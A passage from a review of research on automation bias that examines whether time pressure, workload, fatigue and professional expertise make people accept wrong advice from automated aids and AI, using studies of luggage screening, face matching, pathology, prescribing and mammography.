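The calculation also assumes that the operator and the AI make independent errors. If both rely on the same blurred outline, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kong and colleagues show that someone who overlooks this can do worse with an AI than without one. In one example from their model, a person who is right 76% of the time alone gets advice from an AI that draws 90% of its evidence from things the person has already seen. If the person treats the AI's evidence as entirely new, the advice does harm unless the AI is right more than about 74% of the time.

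A shared cue limited what voting could achieve in the simulated drone teams, and it would do so even if every member followed the best individual policy. Suppose eight operators with d′ = 1 form independent impressions of each object and all receive the same 85% reliable cue. Under that policy, each operator is right 86% of the time, but the team is right only about 85% of the time if they vote. If they pooled what each had seen and counted the cue once, they would be right about 95% of the time.

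## Does time pressure make people accept more wrong advice?

Several experiments have found that people rely on an automated aid more when they have less time, but it is much less certain that they also accept more of its wrong advice. Most researchers have measured only overall accuracy, and the few who separately counted how often people accepted wrong advice did not have many cases to count.

### Good aids and bad aids

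In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated uncrewed-aircraft task with an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and how long people had to evaluate its recommendations. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable but worsened it when the aid was unreliable. The researchers suggested that time pressure might stop people from under-using good aids.

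The improvement could occur even if hurried people accepted more of the aid's errors. Suppose an operator copies the aid on 40% of trials, judges the rest alone and gets 75% of those right. Time pressure then raises copying to 60% of trials and changes nothing else. If the aid is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 83% to 87%. If the aid is right 60% of the time, accuracy falls from 69% to 66%. In both cases, the operator copies 50% more wrong recommendations. The number per 100 trials rises from 2 to 3 with the good aid and from 16 to 24 with the poor one.

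Actual time pressure also makes people's own judgement worse, so their poor performance with an unreliable aid has at least two possible causes. They may have followed more bad advice, or they may have noticed less on their own.

In the group's earlier work, people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure complied more and matched or beat it, though those who beat it must have overruled some of its errors. In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) found that time pressure brought less benefit when targets were easy to find. That makes sense, because someone who can easily spot a target has little to gain from copying the aid.

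### Advice before or after inspection

Researchers in Berlin have studied time pressure with simulated airport luggage screening. In one pair of experiments, volunteers had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had an aid of low reliability.

Time pressure lowered performance with or without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only among people working alone when the advice came afterwards. It did not improve anyone's overall performance in either experiment, unlike in the uncrewed-aircraft task. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

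Advice that arrives after the inspection may help because people have already used their few seconds to study the image. They know how sure they are and can defer to the aid if the image confused them. Advice that arrives first may encourage them to stop looking early. However, the researchers tested the two orders in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

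These results combine performance on right and wrong advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, add that the luggage screeners agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. This shows a general problem with following the aid, but not that the shorter time limit made it worse.

In a related experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of each luggage X-ray people looked at. They gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds per bag. The full X-ray appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, and participants had to move a small window over it with the mouse to see each part again. On half of the 240 trials, they first saw advice from an aid that was right 85% of the time.

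People uncovered an average of 47% of the image when the bag contained no weapon and 27% when it did, because they could stop once they had found one. The gap was 22.7 percentage points when people had ten seconds and 16.8 when they had five. It was 18.0 points with the aid and 22.0 without it. Both the shorter deadline and the aid seem to have led people to give up earlier on harmless bags.

The two effects did not reinforce each other, though. Accuracy fell from 90.4% with ten seconds to 83.7% with five, and the drop did not differ significantly with and without the aid. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people depended on the aid more under greater pressure. They point out that the pressure was milder than in the experiments by Rice's group. Correct answers under the five-second limit took 3.2 seconds on average, so on many trials the deadline can't have forced people to guess.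 People also had little reason to copy the aid, which was right 85% of the time, because they were right 88.3% of the time when working alone.

The rules of the task may also have hidden some of the effect of wrong advice. Eight of the aid's nine errors in each block of 60 bags were false alarms, and a missed deadline counted as an answer of "no threat". Someone who ran out of time while searching for a weapon that wasn't there was therefore recorded as rejecting the wrong advice. If a missed deadline had counted as accepting the advice, the same behaviour would have looked like automation bias.

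The results were different with a better aid in Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, where people searched for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people worse at telling target images from others when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People searched less under time pressure and less with the aid, which the researchers take as a sign that they followed it without checking thoroughly. But they did worse than the aid would have alone, so they must also have rejected some good advice. A short search by itself is weak evidence of reliance, because people with less time search less even without an aid.

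### Faces that disappeared before the advice

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) measured how much people relied on automated advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. Its 129 participants looked at pairs of photographs and judged whether both showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer, with no time limit on either answer.

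Each participant judged 26 pairs at each viewing time, and the system misjudged two of them. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that it was right 92.3% of the time. For its errors, they chose from the pairs that a real system came closest to getting wrong.

| Faces visible for | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice (calculated) | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
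| Right after the advice | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Changed their decision | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (calculated) | about 50% | about 51% | about 47% |
| Fall in accuracy after wrong advice, as a share of first accuracy | 44.4% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

People changed their decisions significantly more often after two seconds of viewing than after ten, and the aid improved their accuracy more. Hua and colleagues had also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under time pressure. Accuracy fell after wrong advice at every viewing time, but the size of the fall did not differ significantly between viewing times (p = .290). People who say that time pressure increases reliance without increasing accepted errors usually have this result in mind.

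The lower rows of the table cast doubt on that summary. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that people changed more decisions after two seconds partly because more of their first answers were wrong, so they disagreed with the system more often. When people started out wrong and the advice was right, the share who accepted it rose only from about 47% to 50%. By this calculation, roughly two-thirds of the additional corrections occurred because people had more mistakes to correct.

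Their willingness to accept wrong advice seems to have risen more. On the pairs the system got wrong, they lost 31% of their initial accuracy after ten seconds and 44% after two. The significance test instead compared the falls in percentage points, and accuracy can fall only on pairs that people got right at first. The published averages imply that a little over 40% of first answers to these pairs were right after two seconds, and about 50% after ten. Losing 44% of the smaller figure and 31% of the larger one produces nearly equal falls of roughly 18 and 16 points.

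The difference between 31% and 44% is still weak evidence. It rests on somewhat more than 100 right first answers at each viewing time, and it is only about twice its standard error even if one treats every answer as independent. The comparison also stands out only once one has seen the data. And people lost as much accuracy after five seconds as after two, which is odd if the effect grows steadily with time pressure.

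If the difference is real, it may be because more of the hurried people's right first answers were lucky guesses, which they were willing to give up. In that case, they need not have given the system more weight than it deserved. On pairs that the system got wrong, people switched to its answer 33% of the time when they had called their first answer a guess, but 6.7% of the time when they had been definite. However, people's stated confidence was broadly similar at all three viewing times, so this explanation works only if they sensed a difference that their ratings didn't capture.

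Participants would have done better to rely on the system more. Copying it every time would have made them right on 92.3% of the pairs, far more than they managed at any viewing time. The faces disappeared before the advice appeared, so participants couldn't check it against anything but their memory. The experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing less of the evidence. It can't show whether a deadline makes people skip a check they would otherwise have made.

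### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues kept the evidence visible alongside the advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and two weeks later with an AI's prediction. Each time, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

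Negative consultations across the 25% threshold, the measure of accepted errors here, occurred in 19 of 280 decisions without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% each. The equal counts don't rule out an effect of time pressure, because the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about four percentage points even if the decisions were independent. A rise from 7% to 11%, which would be a large increase for patients, could easily have gone undetected.

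Rosbach and colleagues also report that reliance rose from .48 to .54 with the countdown (p = .017). They used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. In the same notation (first estimate I, advice A, final estimate F), it is

reliance = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The vertical bars mean that the measure ignores the direction of each difference and counts only its size. Suppose an expert first estimates 30%, the AI says 10%, and the expert's final answer is 40%. The expert has moved away from the advice, so the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but this measure gives 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. Any inconsistency between someone's two estimates can therefore look like reliance. Without the AI, the experts' estimates were on average 13.6 percentage points from the true value with unlimited time and 15.3 points with the countdown. If the countdown also made their estimates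 less consistent, it could have raised the reliance score without making anyone follow the AI more.

In a second analysis, which avoids the problem of direction, Rosbach and colleagues predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The weight on the AI's prediction was .41 without the countdown and .48 with it, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from .57 to .50. This supports the idea that reliance on the AI increased, although they did not test whether the weights differed significantly. But the weights would also shift this way if first estimates were less consistent under the countdown, because the analysis gives less weight to an unreliable predictor.

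Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The 19 final estimates that counted as negative consultations were 19.4 points from the true value on average without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. But the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17.4 and 20.7 points. The difference between the averages is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The researchers reported the difference descriptively and did not test it.

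The experts seemed to distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's prediction a weight of .74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and .30 when it was further away. This probably overstates their skill, because the first group of decisions includes many unusually poor first estimates, which people tend to improve on the second time even without help. A researcher could test whether time pressure weakens the ability to reject bad advice by calculating the two weights separately for decisions with and without the countdown, as the participants' data are public.

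The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth overall, but in the 67 cases where they followed it across the 25% threshold, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times.

### Where a deadline leaves less time to check

The clearest report that people accept more wrong advice under time pressure comes from a task in which checking the advice takes time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had participants choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. Participants used the automation less accurately when they had 12 seconds instead of 25, even when the display revealed more about the advice. According to Salatino and colleagues, these participants also detected fewer of the automation's errors.

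People have to compare the vehicles to reject bad advice in this task, and a shorter time limit lets them compare less. In the face-matching task, nobody could check the advice at any viewing time, so shortening the time could not reduce checking. This could explain why accepted errors clearly increased in the vehicle task but not in the face-matching task. The advice may not have caused all of the extra errors, though, because a 12-second limit also makes choosing a vehicle harder without advice.

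Salatino and colleagues studied a similar question with 36 military cadets and officers, who played drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack, some clearly ruled it out, and others required weighing a military advantage against a risk to civilians or infrastructure. In the AI condition, participants saw a recommendation after reviewing the scenario and before deciding.

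The researchers expected time pressure to increase over-reliance, but the scenario is the only factor they report as affecting the share of attacks. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clear cases for attack, 1.8% of the clear cases against and 60.3% of the dilemmas. These averages are a weak measure of reliance. Suppose the AI recommended attacking in half of the dilemmas and holding back in the rest. People who followed it more under pressure would attack more often when it recommended attacking and less often when it recommended holding back, so the overall share might not change. In the clear cases, participants were nearly unanimous, which left little room for time pressure to show an effect.

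Participants also felt less responsible for their decisions under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 70.8 when they had 4 seconds and 73.3 when they had 15. Salatino and colleagues link this to over-reliance, but people could feel less responsible for a rushed decision whether or not they had followed the AI.

### Why the results are hard to compare

"Time pressure" means very different demands in these experiments. A deadline can affect reliance only if it is shorter than the time people would otherwise take. People with no time limit usually match a pair of faces in five or six seconds, so Hua and colleagues' ten-second limit put almost no pressure on participants, and their five-second limit put on only a little. Ten seconds might be a real constraint for a pathologist examining a complicated tissue image.

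Which step the deadline shortens also matters. The face-matching participants were, if anything, slightly more willing to change their minds after a shorter look, although anchoring on a first answer should make people stick to it more under pressure. But they had unlimited time to reconsider, so this doesn't rule out anchoring when people have to revise an answer quickly. The delayed cues in the drone follow-up came closer to that situation because operators had to deal with the cue and the deadline together.

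Whether advice comes before or after inspection also involves a trade-off. Inspecting first gives people an independent view, which is some protection against a wrong recommendation. But advice can also tell them what to check, and if it arrives when their time is up, they can't check it. Under a deadline, the order that leads people to accept fewer wrong recommendations probably depends on whether a quick first look is enough to reveal that the advice is wrong. The luggage experiments found that people performed better overall with late advice, but that doesn't settle which order leads them to accept fewer wrong recommendations.

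How accurate people are before they see the advice limits what any of these designs can detect. If they are already nearly perfect, an aid has little to correct. Hua and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their experiment, which used easier faces. The results went in the predicted direction but were not significant, despite a large sample. Wrong advice also has few right answers to overturn when people start out mostly wrong on the critical items.

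The most serious obstacle is probably that experiments include too few cases of wrong advice. Suppose time pressure raises the share of correct first answers that people abandon after wrong advice from 31% to 41%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting this increase would need about 360 correct first answers followed by wrong advice in each condition, roughly three times as many as in the face-matching data. With the same 129 people and an equally accurate system, it would need nearly 80 pairs of faces at each viewing time instead of 26.

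## Do extra tasks, hard-to-check advice and fatigue have the same effect?

Operators may not check advice if they face a deadline, have other tasks to do, find the checking difficult or are tired. Researchers have studied all of these conditions, but the best-known evidence, from people doing several tasks at once, concerns failures that the automation did not signal rather than wrong advice.

### Busy operators and silent failures

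In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the instruments for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose system varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

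*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a closely matching experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults did the same three tasks, with 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The system caught either 14 or nine of them, leaving two or seven for the person to find. When it caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

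After the fourth block, people whose system kept changing were finding over 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the others were still finding few. Whether the unchanging system caught 14 malfunctions or nine made no significant difference, so the rarity of its failures can't explain the result. A lack of skill can't explain it either, because both groups had high detection rates when they did everything by hand during training.

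The extra tasks did not cause the problem by themselves, since people with the changeable system had the same tasks and did well. The problem apparently required both a busy operator and an aid that never varied. The tasks did compete for attention, though. In a companion experiment, people steered better when the computer took over one of the other two tasks, although practice generally reduced such benefits.

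The missed malfunctions are omission errors. The aid made no recommendation when it failed, and an operator busy with the fuel pumps could miss the pointer without checking the green light. The researchers also told people to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but still required them to catch whatever the automation missed. Some of the neglect may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of the instructions.

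A wrong recommendation works differently because it draws the operator's attention to the problem. A busy operator might accept it to save time, or might check it as carefully as anyone else once prompted. To find out, researchers would have to make the aid report false malfunctions and compare operators who have other tasks with operators who don't.

### How much work it takes to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias can occur even when people have only one task, contrary to the common view that it requires several. In those cases, the task typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring for one, and the automation's output was hard to verify. They therefore considered the difficulty of checking more important than the number of tasks.

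This could explain why people with nothing else to do rarely missed a malfunction in the flight simulation. Anyone looking at the meters can see that a pointer has shifted. Checking a diagnosis may require finding and comparing several pieces of information, which takes effort even without any other task.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) summarises an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that offers some support. People monitored a system less well when they had to remember the critical values for four kinds of number than when they watched gauges with the critical regions marked. But the experiment again tested whether people noticed problems, not whether they accepted wrong advice.

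The review compares tasks that differ in many ways besides the effort of checking, and few of the studies it covers reported a significance test against a control condition. Testing the idea would require an experiment that varies the demands of a single task and counts both kinds of error.

### False alerts in complex and interrupted prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and their co-workers ran an experiment of this kind with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Every patient's list included one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. For three patients the system gave a correct alert, for three it gave no alerts because the checking was switched off, and for three it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one.

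A student who left out the safe medicine because of the false alert made a commission error. The researchers had told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always double-check them in the system's built-in drug reference.

Simple cases had three medicines and complex ones had eight, along with more symptoms, test results and other details that might make a medicine unsafe. In a third version, the researchers interrupted a simple case with a brief secondary task while the student was looking up a drug to check it. The student had to find three pieces of information, hold them in memory and calculate a dose before continuing.

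| | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a safe medicine, alerts switched off | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Left out a safe medicine after a false alert | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |
| Increase with the false alert, in percentage points | 65.8 | 53.5 | 51.7 |

The false alerts had a very large effect, but neither complexity (p = .35) nor interruptions (p = .08) significantly changed how many students followed them, and students made fewer errors in both conditions. Judging by the p-values, an increase of more than about five percentage points is unlikely in either case. These results are more informative than the null results for time pressure, which couldn't rule out large increases. Omission errors didn't rise significantly either. When the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine, 79% of students missed it in simple cases, with or without an interruption, and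 75% missed it in complex ones.

The extra harm from the false alert was about 14 points smaller in complex cases than in simple ones, mostly because students left out more safe medicines on their own when the case was complex. This difference is only about twice its standard error, assuming the answers are independent, so it is weak evidence that complexity protects anyone.

The students' workload may not have risen enough to matter. With the alerts switched off, they missed the dangerous medicine in 45.8% of simple cases and 48.3% of complex ones, so the added material made it only slightly harder to find. The interruption was also easy to recover from, because half-finished orders stayed on the screen. However, Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which harder cases did make general practitioners less accurate without advice, but difficulty also had no effect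 on commission errors.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) is a later analysis of the same experiment that used the system's log to see what students had checked. When students used the drug reference at all, they spent 33.6% of their time on it in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. But complex cases took longer, with a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds against 2 minutes 45 seconds, partly because there were more prescriptions to enter. Multiplying the shares by these times gives roughly one minute in the reference in either kind of case, though in complex cases students spread that minute over more medicines.

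The students opened the entry for the medicine with the false alert about as often in complex cases as in simple ones, which may explain why complexity did not increase commission errors. The alert named the medicine, so they knew which entry to open however many others were on the list. Students who didn't open the entry were more likely to follow the alert. But as in the life-support task, looking at the evidence did not guarantee that people used it, and 45.9% of the students who opened the entry still followed the alert.

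The experiment only partly tests Lyell and Coiera's idea. Adding medicines to the list mainly gave students more things they could check, and it increased the work needed to refute one false alert much less. A direct test would keep the patient and the alert the same and vary how many pages the student had to read to discover that the alert was wrong. The students also had no time limit or competing duties, so they could take longer on harder cases, which a doctor on a busy ward often can't do.

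### After twenty hours awake

Fatigue differs from the other kinds of load because it reduces people's capacity without changing the task. Researchers in Berlin studied it with the life-support simulation. Thirty-two engineering students each worked two four-hour sessions, one during the day and one from four in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. An aid diagnosed the faults for them in the middle part of each session. It gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was the daytime session for half of the students and the night session for the rest.

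The students checked more when they were tired, although the researchers had thought they might save effort by checking less. At night they opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 92% and 19.6 seconds by day. Seven of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis by day accepted it, but only one of the 16 who met it at night did.

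Students working without the aid diagnosed more than 90% of faults correctly, so the wrong advice probably caused most of the daytime errors. The difference between day and night is statistically significant, but one more error at night would have made it non-significant, at least on an exact test. Each group had also already worked a session at the other time of day, so the groups had different experience of the aid when it gave the wrong diagnosis.

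The extra care had a drawback. At night the students became slower at clicking on the icon, one of their two side tasks, as the session went on, even while the aid was helping them. They recorded carbon dioxide levels, the other side task, about as well as by day. Some students had a more automated aid that carried out the repair once they approved it. When this aid was switched off and they had to manage faults by hand again, they had more trouble at night than by day.

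The students seem to have known they were impaired and compensated by concentrating on the main task. They rated their workload higher at night, particularly the effort, so in this experiment higher perceived workload went with fewer commission errors. The researchers suggest that tired people may check more only when the job is otherwise undemanding. The students had time to be careful because they faced only six faults in 40 minutes, but a controller handling many aircraft might not have that time. Results from one night without sleep in a laboratory are also weak evidence of how people perform when they have worked tired for weeks and no longer notice it.

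The daytime results offer some support for the part of the attentional model that earlier experiments failed to confirm. The seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on. For the critical fault, they opened an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings, while the nine who rejected the diagnosis opened all of them.

### When workload is only a rating

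In these experiments, the researchers chose which participants had the harder task or went without sleep for a night. In other studies, researchers asked people how heavy their workload felt and compared the answers with what they did. That comparison can't establish whether the feeling caused the behavior or the behavior caused the feeling.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army study in which seventeen military aviators completed four five-minute trials. In each trial they simultaneously tracked a target, monitored instruments, handled communications and managed resources. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance slipped.

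Aviators reported a higher workload when they followed a prompt than when they ignored one (average ratings of 20.8 and 15.9). Busy people may accept more help, or supervising the automation might itself have felt demanding. Some prompts may also have come at harder moments, when the aviators felt busier and needed the help more.

The researchers did vary the order in which difficulty rose and fell during a trial, and this had no significant effect on how much the aviators used the automation. This was a weak test, because both orders mixed easy and hard periods, averaging 6.0 and 7.2 on the researchers' difficulty scale.

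More time with the automation on was associated with better scores, by about one point for each additional 10% of the time, but not with lower perceived workload (p = .957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation, so handing over a task did not make the job feel easier. Alternatively, the aviators may have switched it on at the hardest moments, and it could have made those moments easier without bringing their workload ratings below the average for the rest of the trial.

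None of this measures commission errors. Aviators who followed a prompt were accepting help with a task, and the researchers did not count how often aviators let the automation's mistakes stand.

In the prescribing experiment, by contrast, students who missed an unflagged error had experienced lower cognitive load than students who caught it. Cognitive load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who didn't. As with the difficulty ratings in Skitka's flight study, this may be because checking is hard work. An employer who used workload ratings to find the people most at risk of automation bias might therefore pick out the most careful ones.

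Some designers nevertheless plan systems around the assumption that load makes people worse at reviewing AI output. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating a submarine crew's load from the vessel's depth, the number of nearby contacts and similar data, then holding back low-value cybersecurity alerts when the load is high. They expect an overloaded operator either to abandon the display or to approve whatever the AI outputs. If some operators did one and some the other, average reliance on the AI might not change, even though both kinds of error became more common. Conklin and colleagues have not run an experiment, and they describe their central claim, that such data can predict when human review gets worse, as a hypothesis.

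### Which kinds of load raise commission errors

Researchers have deliberately varied several kinds of load, but they have clearly reported that people accepted more wrong advice only under a shorter deadline. That result comes from the vehicle-selection task, where the advice may not have caused all the extra errors. More complex cases and brief interruptions did not increase commission errors in the prescribing experiment, and sleep loss reduced them in one small study. Multitasking does increase omission errors, at least when the aid's reliability never changes. The multitasking experiments do not show whether it also increases commission errors, and the prescribing experiment does not show what happens when a single recommendation becomes much harder to check.

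## Do trained professionals follow wrong advice too?

Many of the people in the experiments so far were students or volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. Professionals follow wrong advice as well, even in their own field. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and co-workers, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

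More recent experiments have tested radiologists, doctors and teachers. They provide little evidence about workload, because most of them varied the advice but not the working conditions. One of the few exceptions gave pathologists a ten-second countdown, but it included too few cases of wrong advice to rule out a large effect from time pressure.

### Radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

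| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a difference mainly when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying. They were right on about 62% of the 40 mammograms, compared with the 70% they would have gotten right by copying every suggestion.

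These differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. The trade publication *Diagnostic Imaging* reported that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 55% of the time alone, for example, the correct suggestions helped them by about 25 points and the wrong ones hurt them by about 35. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and made so many errors. It's hard to say which way that biases the result. Frequent errors should make people more suspicious than they would be of a good system, but radiologists may take less care when no patient is at risk.

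A pilot study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, published in July 2026, did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark properly, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, mostly through omission errors.

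False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms where the tool marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts. That would explain why the prompts did no harm, but not why readers improved. The tool's scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region without the tool, but only two did when it showed three prompts with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%.

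The readers may instead have become less willing to recall patients by the second round, for reasons unrelated to the tool. That would lower sensitivity and raise the number of normal mammograms they cleared, which is the pattern Chen and colleagues found. Comparison with a group that read the same cases twice without AI would show how much of the change the tool caused. The eye-tracking results don't show which explanation is right. Readers looked at the missed cancers slightly less with the tool (0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47), a difference that seems too small to explain a 32-point fall.

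*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a clearer comparison by experience for false alarms on brain scans. Nine readers each looked at 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. If the groups were equal in size, each set of 30 readings came from just three people, too few to conclude that very experienced readers are unaffected by false alarms.

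Professionals who read an image correctly may still let a wrong AI estimate change how they manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose both a BI-RADS category and a management plan. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, their management decisions became significantly worse, but their BI-RADS accuracy did not decline significantly. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the management plan to follow the AI's error. In the life-support simulation, nearly everyone who noticed a conflict with the aid acted on it. The residents' choices suggest that this doesn't hold for every profession, perhaps because the right management plan is less certain than a gauge reading.

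### Doctors with a chatbot, and nursing students with a risk score

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

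Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% when all the recommendations were error-free and 73.3% when three of the six cases came with bad advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the difference on the affected cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the bad advice.

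This is good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice. It can't show how much the training helped, because everyone had taken it. The control group received correct advice, so the 14-point difference combines the loss of good recommendations with the harm from bad ones, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Doctors with no AI would probably have scored between the two groups.

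In a larger experiment, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, asked participants to rate their concern for ten past intensive-care patients on a scale from 0 to 10. In some conditions, the screen showed an AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes highlighting relevant data, or both. The researchers report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

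Performance here is the gap between people's average concern for emergency patients and their average concern for other patients. Suppose that without AI those averages were 7 and 4, a gap of 3 points. The gap would disappear if people did 100% worse, so doing 120% worse means they were slightly more worried about the patients who were in no danger.

The percentages describe the extremes of the AI's performance rather than a typical mistake. The AI also struggled with some cases that people handled easily on their own, so their accuracy had a lot of room to drop. But the comparison with unaided judgement is a strength, because it shows that the misleading predictions made people's judgements worse.

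Every participant could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so contrary evidence was on the screen. The AI's highlighted notes made little difference when its prediction was also shown. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A lack of available evidence doesn't explain this well, although some participants may not have read what was on the screen.

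Of the 462 participants, 450 were nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and only 12 were licensed nurses, though accounts of the study often refer to them all as "nurses". The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 people are far too few to establish how practising nurses would respond. The study is therefore weaker evidence about professionals than the studies of radiologists and doctors.

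### Teachers who could work out the right answer

These experiments don't show whether people follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine or because any suggestion would influence them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by changing only the stated source of the advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an AI. A list marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers, who saw four right answers (a fair grade of 8), and too lenient for the others, who saw one (a fair grade of 2).

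The outcome was how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who accepted the suggestion would be 3 points off in either case.

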